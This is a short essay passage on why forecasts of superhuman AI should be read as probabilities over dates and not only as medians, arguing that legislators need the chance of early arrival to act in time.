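Warnings that come too late also do harm. Joseph Ripberger and colleagues found that people trusted their local forecasters less if they thought the forecasters had missed tornadoes or raised false alarms. A late warning leaves too little time to act. If a federal law took two years to write, pass and enforce, an official who waited to start until most experts expected superhuman AI within a year would get the law at least a year too late, if the experts were right.

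A legislator needs to know the chance that the AI being forecast arrives before a law could take effect, and a median doesn't give it. Two forecasters can both have a median of 2040 while one gives a 1% chance by 2028 and the other 15%. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave a median of 2047 but also put the chance by 2027 at one in ten. A legislator who remembered only 2047 had no reason to hurry. Planning only for the early date is also a mistake. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks superintelligence in 2027 is a realistic possibility, but argues that a plan which fails if it takes longer is also a bad plan.
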